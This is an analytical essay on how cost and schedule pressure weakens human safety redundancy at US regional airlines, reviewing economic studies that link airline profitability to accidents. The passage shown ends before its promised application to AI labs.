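# How labor cost pressure erodes safety redundancy: the regional airline record and what it predicts for AI labs

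## Redundant safety roles and the regional airline business

Safety redundancy means having a second person, team or system able to catch an error that the first has missed. Aircraft have duplicate hydraulic systems and load paths, and organizations pay people to check work that others have already done. A common worry is that firms in competitive industries cut these people to save money, since on most days they find nothing, and hire them back only when a regulator insists. US regional airlines, the smaller carriers that fly many short routes under contract for the large ones, are a good place to test that worry. They came under heavy scrutiny after Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in New York State in February 2009. The same worry now applies to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, where some staff test models for dangerous abilities or can hold back a release.

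Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied redundancy among people on the flight decks of aircraft carriers. In a passage reprinted on the website Remembered Sky, they define operational redundancy as the ability to get a task done "if the primary unit fails or falters". A person, unlike a pump, usually falters rather than stops, and keeps working while tired, distracted or confidently wrong.

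### Who checks whom at an airline

The most familiar human backup is the second pilot. US rules require at least two pilots in the cockpit of a scheduled airliner. The first officer, who is second in command, watches the captain's flying, challenges mistakes and can take over. An inspector signs off certain critical repairs, and Part 121 (the federal safety rules for scheduled airlines) bars the mechanic who did such a repair from inspecting it. A dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility with the captain for planning and releasing the flight.

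Airlines also keep reserve crews. In a *Written Statement* to a House subcommittee, Black (2026), president of the Regional Airline Association, the carriers' trade body, said that reserve pools have grown and that they cover weather, maintenance, illness and other disruptions. Reserves make it easier for a captain who is too tired to fly to stand down, though they don't catch errors directly. Without a reserve, either the airline cancels the flight or the tired captain flies it.

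Outside the company, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies airlines, approves their training programs and can ground their aircraft.

Airlines don't list safety redundancy separately in their accounts, so an outsider can't simply look up whether an airline has cut it. SkyWest, the largest US regional airline, had 15,775 employees at the end of 2025, including 5,354 pilots, 1,728 maintenance technicians and 199 dispatchers, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*) for that year. These figures don't separate the people who check work from those who do it, because most of these employees do both.

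These people are also not equally independent. An independent check comes from someone who did not do the work and does not answer to those who gain from passing it. An FAA inspector meets both conditions. The airline's maintenance inspector meets the first, but is paid by the company that wants the aircraft back in service. A first officer sits in the same cockpit as the captain, often after equally little sleep, and may be hoping for promotion at the same airline.

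### What independence is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that two checkers each miss 1 error in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of their misses share a cause, such as a misleading instrument or the same gap in training. Both checkers then miss 1 error in 1,000 for that shared reason. The rest of their misses are still independent, and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is 0.00108, or about 1 in 900. Nearly eleven times as many errors get through as when all the misses were independent, even though each checker is as good as before.

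Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause disables the main safeguard and its backup together. The standard aviation example is mechanical. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. If a common cause affects all three checkers, adding the third improves the figure only from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000, and adding more won't lower it further.

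Fatigue can be a common cause of missed errors even when each person's record looks fine. Suppose two pilots on the same roster are both rested on nine flights in ten and miss nothing, but on the tenth both are exhausted and each misses 10 errors in 100. Over the month, each pilot misses 1 error in 100. Because all their misses fall on the same flights, both pilots miss the same error 1 time in 1,000, ten times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

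A backup can also lose value when the two checkers' errors are independent. If the second checker is so inexperienced or overworked that they miss 30 errors in 100, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.30, or 3 in 1,000. That is thirty times as many as the original pair missed, though still fewer than the 1 in 100 that the first checker would miss alone.

A firm can lose a safeguard by removing the role or by filling it with someone too tired, inexperienced, busy or dependent to do the check well. Only removal shows up in a headcount. The law requires a second pilot in an airline cockpit, so any saving on that role has to come through pay, experience, training or rest, and a headcount at a struggling regional carrier would show no missing first officers.

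Scott Sagan makes a respectable argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can make things worse. He was writing about the rush to put more guards on US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. In an extract quoted on the website Farnam Street, he warns that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact", so an extra component may introduce a fault that disables all of them. He also worried about shirking, where each guard relaxes because there are others. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn notes that Sagan concedes this.

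The arithmetic supports Bunn on cuts. Even the pair with a shared cause lets through about one-ninth as many errors as a single checker, so a flawed second check is usually still worth having. Shirking could cancel that gain, but only if it made the first checker about nine times worse.

### How regional airlines came to fly so much

The federal government controlled the fares and routes of US airlines until the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The large carriers then rebuilt their networks around hubs, where passengers from many smaller cities change planes. *The Economics That Have Shaped the Evolution of Connecting Smaller Markets* (Swelbar, 2025) traces what followed. Swelbar is an industry analyst who blames government rules and pilot unions for much of the sector's trouble, but he is candid about the economics.

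In the 1980s, small airlines fed the hubs with propeller aircraft of roughly 9 to 30 seats, on flights averaging about 200 miles. In 1993 Comair, Delta's partner in Cincinnati, introduced the 50-seat regional jet, which could reach cities 400 to 1,000 miles from a hub. Mainline airlines, the large carriers that sell the tickets, found it cheaper to buy such flights from a regional than to operate them with bigger aircraft and more expensive crews. Amid the bankruptcies of the 2000s, four large network airlines went from flying the equivalent of 1,896 small mainline jets in 2000 to 1,167 in 2007, and regional jets took over the routes. According to Swelbar, low wages at the regionals had helped pay for higher wages at the mainline carriers for decades.

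The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (the DOT Inspector General) examines the work of the FAA. In *Growth of Domestic Airline Code Sharing Warrants Increased Attention* (2013), it found that regionals operated 61% of the flights that American, Delta, United and US Airways advertised in 2011, up from 40% in 2000. It put the regionals' share of all scheduled US passenger flights in 2013 at over half.

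The share has since fallen. According to the Regional Airline Association's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), regionals made 40% of US departures in 2019, 35% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. Black put the figure for 2025 at about one in three. The Inspector General and the association may have counted departures differently, which could explain part of the drop from "over half" to 40%. The fall after 2019 is real, and Swelbar thinks the sector probably peaked that year.

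### What a regional airline is paid for

Most regional flying is done under capacity purchase agreements, in which a mainline airline pays a regional airline a fixed fee to operate flights. At SkyWest, these agreements brought in about 84% of flying revenue in 2025. The mainline airline sets the schedule and ticket prices, keeps the fares and pays for the fuel. The regional airline supplies the crews and maintenance. It receives a set amount for each departure and each hour of operation, a monthly sum for each aircraft, and bonuses for completing flights and running on time.

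This shelters the regional from much of the risk. The fee stays the same if fuel doubles in price or half the seats are empty, but it also doesn't rise when the flight is full and fares are high. In a letter to two members of Congress, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2017) concluded that because regionals can't raise fares or add baggage charges, they often have to control costs to become or stay profitable.

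Regional airlines control few of their costs. The mainline airline covers fuel, compensates the regional for owning the aircraft, and reimburses certain airport charges. The regional also can't spread its costs over more seats, because the mainline pilots' union contracts limit regional aircraft to at most 76 seats. SkyWest describes the remaining costs as mainly labor and training, maintenance, and overhead. The mainline airlines pay for these at rates fixed in advance, which covered about 93% of SkyWest's operating costs on partners' flights in 2025. SkyWest keeps the difference if its actual costs are below the rate and bears it if they are above.

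That 93% includes every human safeguard inside the airline: the first officer, the maintenance inspector, the dispatcher, the reserve crew, and their training hours.

The 2025 accounts only partly support the claim that labor is an unusually large expense for regional airlines. In the table, the figures for individual carriers come from SkyWest and from Republic Airways (2026), another large regional, and the figures for the whole industry come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *US Airlines gained $6.0 billion in 2025, a decrease over 2024* (2026). Some percentages are calculated from the published totals.

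| 2025 | Labor, share of operating expenses | Labor share with fuel left out | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWest | 45.3% | 47.0% | 15.2% |
| Republic Airways | 50.6% | no separate fuel figure | 10.0% |
| All 25 US scheduled passenger airlines | 37.8% | 45.4% | 4.5% |

Most of SkyWest's apparent difference from the industry disappears when fuel is excluded. Labor is a large share of a regional airline's costs mainly because someone else pays for the other big items. Even so, a 10% rise in wages with no change in rates would have cost SkyWest about $156 million in 2025, or a quarter of its operating profit, and Republic about 45% of its operating profit.

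The last column shows that in 2025 both carriers had a much higher operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) than the industry as a whole, so regionals are not always in financial trouble. But part of that profit goes to interest on aircraft financing, and these two carriers are survivors. Black counts thirteen regional bankruptcies or liquidations since 2009, though she attributes them to a pilot shortage. Any cost pressure on a carrier like SkyWest today comes less from thin margins than from competition for the next round of contracts. Mainline airlines award flying partly on low operating cost, and SkyWest warns its investors that competitors may accept lower rates.

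A regional airline doesn't fully control its labor costs, either. It has to pay enough to hire the pilots it needs, and pilot pay rose sharply once qualified pilots became scarce after 2013.

### Pressure on costs and pressure on time

The agreements create a second pressure, which is easy to confuse with the first. Of the 13 contracts the DOT Inspector General obtained for the 2013 audit, 12 contained financial incentives for on-time performance. Some also penalized the regional airline for missing its targets, or made payment depend on a minimum, such as completing 95% of scheduled flights. These terms give the airline's captains and mechanics a reason to hurry that is unrelated to salaries.

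Pressure to cut costs and pressure to keep to schedule can conflict. Reserve crews are expensive, but they prevent cancellations, and a regional loses revenue when it cancels flights. The bonuses therefore give regionals some reason to keep reserve crews. They give much less reason to keep experienced first officers, whose extra skill at noticing the captain's mistakes will hardly ever affect the completion rate.

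The contracts treat safety mostly as a minimum to be met. SkyWest's partners can end their agreements early if it fails to meet certain safety standards, and Part 121 holds regional and mainline carriers to the same legal minimum. Five mainline carriers in the 2013 audit had also set up safety programs with their regional partners, some more thorough than others. The auditors couldn't say whether the payment terms themselves do any harm. The FAA had no way of knowing, because it regarded the agreements as purely financial and did not review them.

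### The argument in four premises

The contracts give regional airlines a motive to economize on safety staff. Whether they did so, and whether it mattered, are further questions. The full argument, from airline payrolls to AI labs, needs four premises:

1. Cost pressure falls on backup safety staff, so that firms remove their roles or weaken their checks.
2. These cuts raise the risk of accidents.
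3. Firms do not reverse the cuts unless someone makes them.
4. AI labs resemble airlines in the respects that matter.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. An airline might hire less experienced first officers but make up for it with better training, so that the first premise holds and the second fails. It might raise pay and standards on its own after a bad year, contrary to the third. The fourth depends a good deal on the kind of pressure, since a lab racing a competitor to release a model may have plenty of money for evaluators but no time to wait for their results.

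## Why cost pressure falls on backup safety staff

An airline that cuts a safety role is certain to save the salary immediately. The cut also slightly raises the chance of an accident, but that accident may not happen for decades and would mostly hurt people outside the company. The first premise, that cost pressure falls on backup safety staff, is based on this imbalance.

Suppose a role costs $150,000 a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The firm has a 99.5% chance of avoiding such an accident for ten years with the role, and a 99.0% chance without it. A manager who cuts the role will almost certainly have saved $1.5 million after a decade and had no accident, but the lack of an accident is almost no evidence that the cut was wise.

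Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* makes a similar point about real airlines, that even a very careless one may go several years without a visible rise in its crash rate. The effects of cutting any safety spending are slow to show, but this problem is worst for backup roles. An airline with too few captains cancels flights the same day, while one with overstretched maintenance inspectors keeps flying. Savage also cites a 1986 argument by the aviation writer John Nance that airline vice presidents in charge of maintenance or operations find budget cuts hard to resist because they can't easily quantify the risk that a particular cut adds.

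There is a limit to how far this should go. Savage, who is an economist, writes the expected safety cost of a flight as

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

where S is the chance that the flight does not crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. Prevention gets steadily more expensive as S approaches 1. The total is lowest where the last bit of prevention costs exactly as much as it saves in expected crash costs, or e′(S) = D. An airline that cuts below that level loses money by doing so, and a rational one stops there. But D counts only what the airline itself would pay. The smaller D is relative to the total harm, the more safety roles an airline can profitably cut.

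### Drift toward the limit of safe operation

That calculation assumes that someone compares the costs. After decades of studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that organizations usually become dangerous without any such decision.

Rasmussen pictured daily work as movement within a space that has three edges. Beyond the first the firm goes broke, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from the financial edge by asking for savings, and workers move it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend to lead toward the safety edge. People also discover what saves money or effort by varying how they work from day to day. Rasmussen compared this variation to the random motion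 of gas molecules.

Redundancy makes it hard to see how close a system is to becoming unsafe. When a system has several defenses, a lapse in one has no immediate effect because the others still hold. How much one person can safely relax then depends on how much everyone else has already relaxed, which that person usually doesn't know. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, "the defences are likely to degenerate systematically through time".

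Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. He traced the disaster to problems in several parts of the business, including excess passengers and cargo, time pressure from operations managers, crew working patterns, and the ship's transfer to a port that required a different docking procedure. The people whose decisions led to these problems were each trying to run their own part of the business cheaply, and none could see the whole operation.

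A regional airline could go the same way. The crew scheduler might tighten the rosters, trusting that the first officers are experienced enough to cope. The recruiter might accept less experienced first officers, trusting the training department to bring them up to standard. The training department might shorten its course, trusting the captains to teach the rest on the job. Each saving might be harmless without the other two.

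Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter cost pressure, but only for as long as someone kept them going. He also doubted the value of wide safety margins, since he expected people to use them up. He preferred to show workers where the limit of safe operation was and let them practice working near it.

The evidence for this account is thinner than its influence might suggest. Rasmussen drew on inquiries into the disasters at Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, which leaves out organizations that drifted a little and corrected themselves. Chernobyl was also a Soviet state power station, which hardly fits his description of an "aggressive, competitive environment". And because he gave no rate of drift, an airline with a clean record could be safe or could be close to the limit of safe operation. The account is most useful for explaining how a role can stay filled while the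 check it provides weakens, without anyone having chosen that result. Under this account, a rich but overworked firm would also drift, and overwork is closer than a shortage of money to the pressure in models of races between AI developers.

### Three links between finances and safety

Rasmussen's argument covers any firm in a competitive market. A more specific claim is that firms in financial trouble cut safety further than healthy firms. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, describes three economic models that could explain this difference, based on a lack of cash for investment, limited liability near bankruptcy, and the value of a reputation. Rose considered the models only suggestive and went on to test the link statistically.

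**Lack of cash.** An airline that can't borrow on reasonable terms has to fund investment from its earnings. In a bad year it may put off spending that would eventually pay for itself, such as newer aircraft or more intensive training. If lack of cash were the only link between cost pressure and safety cuts, the airline would resume the spending once it had cash again. That would count against the third premise, that firms don't reverse safety cuts unless someone forces them to.

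Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they have put into a company. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, explains how this might tempt an airline close to insolvency to reduce maintenance and risk an accident. If there is no accident, the shareholders keep the savings and perhaps the company. If an aircraft crashes, they lose a company that was already nearly worthless, while creditors and victims receive less than they are owed.

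Suppose a backup safety role pays $150,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 1 in 2,000. The role is worth $500,000 a year to society. But a firm that can lose only $200 million gains just $100,000 a year from it. Keeping the role costs the firm a net $50,000 a year, so the firm cuts it.

This firm would gain from cutting the role even if it were not close to bankruptcy, because it has little to lose compared with the damage it could do. The role pays for itself once the firm has at least $300 million to lose, so a large airline might keep a role that a small one would cut, even if their flights were equally risky. The small firm would keep the role too if it cost $90,000 a year.

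Rose gives two reasons why a struggling airline might hold back from cutting safety. Bankruptcy can itself be expensive, so the airline has reason to avoid anything that makes it more likely. Failing airlines also often leave the industry through a merger or sale, and an airline hoping for a buyer does not want a recent crash on its record.

A firm that gets a reputation for selling dangerous flights may lose its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied when that threat keeps a seller honest. They assumed that buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but that a cheated buyer tells all the others, and none of them trusts the seller again. Under these assumptions, the seller stays honest only if the profit it expects on future sales is worth more than what it would gain by cheating now. If competition has pushed the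 price down to cost, the seller has no future profit to lose, so it cheats.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated the price that would prevent this. Let c(q) be the cost of producing good quality, c(q₀) the cost of the legal minimum, p the price, and r the interest rate per period. An honest seller earns p − c(q) in every period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times that amount today. A cheat earns p − c(q₀) once and leaves the market. Honesty pays at least as well if

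p ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

Suppose a seat costs $100 to provide safely and $98 at the legal minimum, and the interest rate is 5% a year. If passengers find out about any cut within a year, a premium of 10 cents is enough to deter it. But Shapiro mentions safety features as a quality buyers may struggle to judge even after purchase. In his model, if buyers have a limited chance of discovering the true quality in each period, the interest rate has to be divided by that chance. With a 1 in 100 chance per year, the required premium rises to $10, five times the $2 the airline would save by cutting.

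Mainline airlines award regional flying partly on low cost, so their rates are unlikely to include a generous premium for safety that nobody can see. Still, some regionals have plenty to lose, such as SkyWest, whose healthy profits give its owners a good reason to protect the business. Rose also notes that in some models, firms provide extra safety to build a good reputation.

### Do passengers and investors punish crashes?

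Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, but it can't replace lost customers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) tried to measure how much customers and investors react, using data on 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's share value fell by an average of about 1.5%, or $12 million in 1990 dollars, over two trading days. Rose (1991) reviews these results in *Fear of Flying?*.

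They found almost no loss of demand after accidents before deregulation. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated a total loss of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. This estimate was barely statistically significant. It also implies an average revenue loss of over $100 million, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller fall in share value. Savage adds that airlines may cut fares after a crash, which would hide some of the lost demand.

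Rose also describes a study by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney that separated crashes by cause. After 34 crashes that involved pilot error, the airlines lost an average of $22 million to $31 million in share value. Even at the higher figure, the illustrative role would be worth only $15,500 a year to the airline, about a tenth of its cost.

Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share price movements after accidents. They attributed these to traders who use airline stocks as short-term investments, and concluded that the losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. They disagreed with Borenstein and Zimmerman about the size of the reaction but agreed that the incentive is weak.

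Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, is more optimistic about markets, but he studied aircraft manufacturers. He found that they lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits couldn't explain all of the loss. Rose suspects that a single case accounts for much of this average. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in the four days after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, and another 10% when the FAA grounded the model. After the 1989 United Airlines DC-10 accident, McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the market. About one in three passengers who booked in the first two weeks after the accident avoided DC-10 flights, but within eight weeks bookings had recovered to within 10% of their earlier level.

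Reputation may still discipline airlines even if the penalty for a crash is small. As Rose points out, even a well-run airline has some risk of a crash, so passengers might reasonably treat one crash as bad luck. They might still abandon an airline they caught skimping on safety, and airlines might behave well for fear of that. Studies of crashes can't show whether this is happening or whether passengers simply ignore safety. They do suggest that an airline loses far less from a crash alone than everyone else does.

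### What insurers and employees can see

Insurers pay for crashes, so they have good reason to charge careless airlines more. Mitchell and Maloney estimated an airline's extra insurance costs after an at-fault crash at about $10 million in 1990 dollars. But *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) reports that insurers usually set premiums by the whole industry's record, not each carrier's. Both can be true if insurers raise premiums after a crash but largely ignore staffing beforehand.

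Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and discourage it when they can't. If an insurer covered the full $1 billion in the illustration and could check that the role was filled, it could offer a discount of up to $500,000 a year, and the firm would then keep the role. If the insurer couldn't check, the firm would pay the same premium with or without the role, and would have less reason to keep it than an uninsured firm. An insurer can easily count first officers, but would find it much harder to tell how tired they are or how willing they are to contradict a captain.

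Pilots and flight attendants know more about this, and they are on the aircraft, so Rose expects them to resist safety cuts or demand higher pay for the risk. She adds that their response depends on what other jobs they could get. Employees who would earn much less elsewhere may accept the danger.

### Can passengers judge an airline they didn't choose?

Even an attentive passenger has trouble judging a regional carrier because the mainline airline sells the ticket and usually puts its own brand on the aircraft. Klein and Leffler argue in a footnote that when buyers can't tell sellers apart, poor quality from one damages sales for all of them, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss.

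Passengers could use poor service as a clue to a regional airline's safety if they knew which company operated the flight. Savage cites a study of 21 regional airlines between 1991 and 1997 in which carriers with more service complaints also had more safety incidents, though the same researchers found no such pattern among nine major airlines. A passenger who blames United or Delta for a bad regional flight can't use that experience to avoid the carrier that operated it.

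The January 2025 collision near Washington shows how the commercial loss from a regional airline's crash can fall on the major airline that sold the flight. A regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. American Airlines owns PSA and sold the flight under its American Eagle brand. American estimated that the crash reduced its first-quarter revenue by roughly $200 million, according to AirlineGeeks' *American Sees $200 Million Revenue Hit From January Crash* (2025). That was about 1.6% of the $12.6 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter. Its finance chief expected no long-term effect, according to AviationPros' *American Loses $473M as Demand Falters, Momentum ‘Quickly Shifted’ on Tariffs*.

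An independent regional employs the crew, but the loss would fall first on its mainline partner. The regional's fee doesn't depend on ticket sales, so losing passengers hurts it only if the mainline airline gives it fewer flights or ends the contract.

That gives the mainline airline a reason to do the checking that passengers can't. Rose thought this scrutiny probably made regional partners safer than their size alone would suggest. She cites the small airlines in the Allegheny commuter system, which matched the safety record of the jet carriers between 1970 and 1980, while commuter airlines as a group did much worse. Their record shows that outsourced flying doesn't have to be less safe, but this depends on how much effort the mainline airline puts into checking its partners, which varied among the carriers in the 2013 audit.

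### When regulation already binds

The law may also leave an airline little room to cut. Rose notes that market incentives alone determine the level of safety only when airlines would exceed the FAA's standards anyway. Otherwise the standards also affect it, and compliance depends on its cost, the likelihood that the FAA will notice a violation, and the size of the penalty.

Even if the law required the role in this example, the firm with $200 million to lose would save a net $50,000 a year, before any fine, by leaving it empty. A $1 million fine would deter the firm only if its chance of being caught in any year were above 5%. An inspector could easily catch an empty cockpit seat that often. A weakened check is harder to detect, and it may be legal if the rules don't cover experience or rest.

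Minimum standards also make reputation more effective at keeping firms honest. In Shapiro's model, a higher legal minimum reduces what a firm can save by cheating, so a smaller premium is enough to deter it. This may partly explain why, as Savage reports, comparable airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records.

But standards need inspectors to enforce them, and Moses and Savage argue that the US government didn't expand its oversight enough after deregulation in 1978 to match the new economic conditions. They cite the Flight Safety Foundation, which reported that pilots had on average become considerably less experienced, particularly at commuter and smaller jet airlines. This is evidence that a safety check can weaken even while the post stays filled. The foundation attributed the decline to a surge in demand for pilots, so it isn't evidence that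 airlines weakened the check to save money. Accident rates kept falling over the same period.

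## Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

Researchers can't directly test the second premise, that cutting backup safety staff raises the risk of accidents, because airlines' accounts don't show such cuts. Economists have instead studied whether an airline has more accidents after it has made less money. A link wouldn't prove that cuts to safety staff were responsible, but there should be one if cost pressure makes airlines more dangerous.

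Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. They averaged 1.35 accidents a year each, and about one accident in eight was fatal. The official definition of an accident also covers serious injuries and substantial damage to the aircraft.

Rose treated accidents as a Poisson count, a standard model for rare events that happen independently of each other:

expected accidents = D × exp(a + bm + …)

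D is the airline's number of departures, m is its operating margin in the previous year, and b measures how strongly that margin is linked to accidents. The remaining terms control for the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, and whether it was an Alaskan carrier. Rose used the previous year's margin because the cost of an accident could reduce profits in the year it happens.

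She estimated b at −0.969. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher therefore had about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year (0.969 × 0.076). At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident every 4 million flights. By comparison, Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times the accident rate of similar airlines elsewhere. The estimate is also imprecise. If there were no link, chance would produce an estimate this strong about 7 times in 100.

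### Comparing each airline with itself

Differences in management could also explain the basic result. Managers who are good at making money may also be good at preventing accidents, in which case profit and safety would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own average, testing whether it had more accidents after its less profitable years than after its more profitable ones. This method ignores lasting differences between airlines, such as when one always earns 8% and rarely has accidents while another always earns 2% and has many. The link between profits and accidents became stronger and more precise. Permanent traits of an airline therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it's more likely that money itself matters. The result doesn't rule out something that changes within an airline, such as a new chief executive who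 manages both finances and safety badly.

The table shows the change associated with a 5-percentage-point higher margin, calculated from Rose's estimates. The last column covers incidents, which are hazards that fall short of an accident, at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986.

| Airline size, by departures per year | Number of airlines | Accidents, basic model | Accidents, each airline compared with itself | Reported incidents |
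|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000) | 15 | −11% | −13% | −19% |
| Medium | 14 | −4% | −9% | −13% |
| Large (over 225,000) | 6 | no change | −3% | +4% |

Among the accident results, only the within-airline ones for small and medium carriers are statistically solid, and Rose couldn't rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes. Differences by size are much clearer in the incident data. She suggested that large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely.

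Even the "small" airlines in this sample, such as Air Florida and New York Air, were among the larger ones in the industry. Rose left out all commuter airlines (the small carriers from which today's regionals grew) and most regional ones. In her 1991 review, she explained that there were no reliable financial data for commuters, and that anecdotes suggested they might be quite sensitive to financial pressure. So the best evidence that accidents follow bad years comes from a sample with very few regional airlines.

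About three-quarters of the data also predate deregulation. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, suggested that the result might come from the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could switch sooner to safer second-generation jets. Comparing each airline with itself doesn't rule this out, since an airline could buy new jets after a good year. Money would still be improving safety, but through the aircraft rather than the staff. When Rose split her data into the decades before and after deregulation, higher profits still went with fewer accidents in both, but neither result was precise enough to be conclusive.

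### Studies that disagree

A 1986 study by Devra Golbe found no significant link between profits and accidents. According to Rose, Golbe looked at 11 of the largest domestic airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70, and the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, though the difference could easily have been chance. This contradicts Rose less than it seems to, because Golbe had few accidents to work with and studied the kind of airline for which Rose also found no clear link. William Evans later studied 105 airlines between 1970 and 1987 and got almost the same estimate as Rose, although his data must have included many of the same accidents.

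Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University argued that earlier studies had inconsistent results because they looked for a straight-line relationship between profit and accidents. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. The risk was highest when an airline's profit was close to its target. For every 10% that profit differed from the target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. He found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

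Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realizing it. If he is right, we should worry more about an airline that could still meet its profit target this quarter than about one near bankruptcy, contrary to the limited liability argument. Regional contracts that tie payment to completing a minimum share of flights could create the same temptation at a profitable carrier, though Madsen didn't study them. His result might also explain some of the earlier disagreement, because a straight line fitted to a hump-shaped relationship can slope up or down, depending on which side of the peak most of the airlines are on.

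More recent data are harder to reconcile with Rose's findings. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) tracked 94 US passenger airlines quarterly from 1991 to 2018. In a Poisson model like hers, airlines had more accidents after profitable quarters. The estimate, +0.970, is almost the same size as Rose's but has the opposite sign, although the paper measured profit relative to costs instead of revenue.

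They argued that this result was misleading because airlines have no accidents in most quarters, and they replaced the model with a two-part one. The first part estimates the chance that an airline belongs to a group that has no accidents, and the second estimates how many accidents to expect from the others. More profitable airlines were more likely to be in the accident-free group, but among the other airlines, the more profitable ones had more accidents. This is hard to interpret because any real airline can have an accident, and the overall effect of profit depends on the relative size of these two opposing effects. They also found no link between profit and incidents, where Rose had found the strongest link.

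The averages look a little like Madsen's hump. The model predicted about 0.2 accidents per quarter for airlines with middling margins, against 0.08 for the most profitable 25% of the sample and 0.05 for the least profitable 25%. But these are accidents per airline, not per flight, so the airlines in the middle may have had more accidents simply because they flew more.

*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) used data on 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. When the analysis included financial measures but nothing about who ran the airline, a higher profit margin was associated with fewer accidents. After the characteristics of boards and chief executives were added, the association shrank to about a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. Poor management might explain both the low profits and the accidents. However, adding those characteristics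 also reduced the sample from 2,350 observations to 489, so the loss of some airlines from the sample could instead explain the change.

The result for maintenance spending was more consistent, with airlines that spent a larger share of their revenue on it having significantly fewer accidents in both versions. In the units the paper gives, though, the effect is tiny, with an extra 5% of revenue associated with about 1% fewer accidents. Khadivar and colleagues also found more accidents at airlines whose directors held more seats on other boards. Having overcommitted directors is a kind of weakened check, but directors are far removed from flight operations.

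Pérez-Granja and colleagues list ten earlier studies that reached a clear verdict on whether safety is linked to profitability. Six found a link and four didn't, though the count is rough because it treats Madsen's hump-shaped relationship as a link. The evidence seems good enough to believe that, up to the mid-1980s, small and medium-sized airlines had somewhat more accidents after financially bad years, but it is much less certain that they still do.

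### Fuel prices and the wider economy

Fuel prices are a useful source of financial pressure to study because airlines don't set them, whereas profits depend partly on how well managers run the airline. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, counted accidents and serious incidents at Part 121 airlines in each month from 1990 to 2014, and found typically about five a month. A 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with 8% to 9% more of them three months later, or almost one extra every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market also preceded months with more accidents and serious incidents.

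The effect of fuel was statistically significant only at a delay of three months, and three months seems quick for a cut in training or staffing to start causing accidents.

Stamolampros then tried to find out whether managers' decisions or stressed employees were responsible. He measured managers' decisions by violations of workplace safety rules per inspection, and stress by employees' Glassdoor reviews of their airlines. Violations rose after fuel prices did, and they predicted accidents, while the reviews did not. He concluded that managers' decisions were the more likely cause. But he had 286 months of data on violations and only 80 on reviews, so he was less likely to detect an effect of stress. Also, the workplace rules exist to protect employees from injury, so an airline that breaks them isn't necessarily neglecting flight safety.

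The effect on regional airlines is also harder to assess because their mainline partners usually pay for the fuel. A price rise would reach a regional only indirectly, for instance if the partner then bargained harder over the next contract, and the monthly totals combine regional and mainline airlines.

### Did deregulation make flying more dangerous?

Accident rates fell after deregulation exposed the whole industry to price competition in 1978, although they should have risen if competition erodes safety. Rose found that total accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The rates stayed close to the trend of 1955 to 1977, but were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990.

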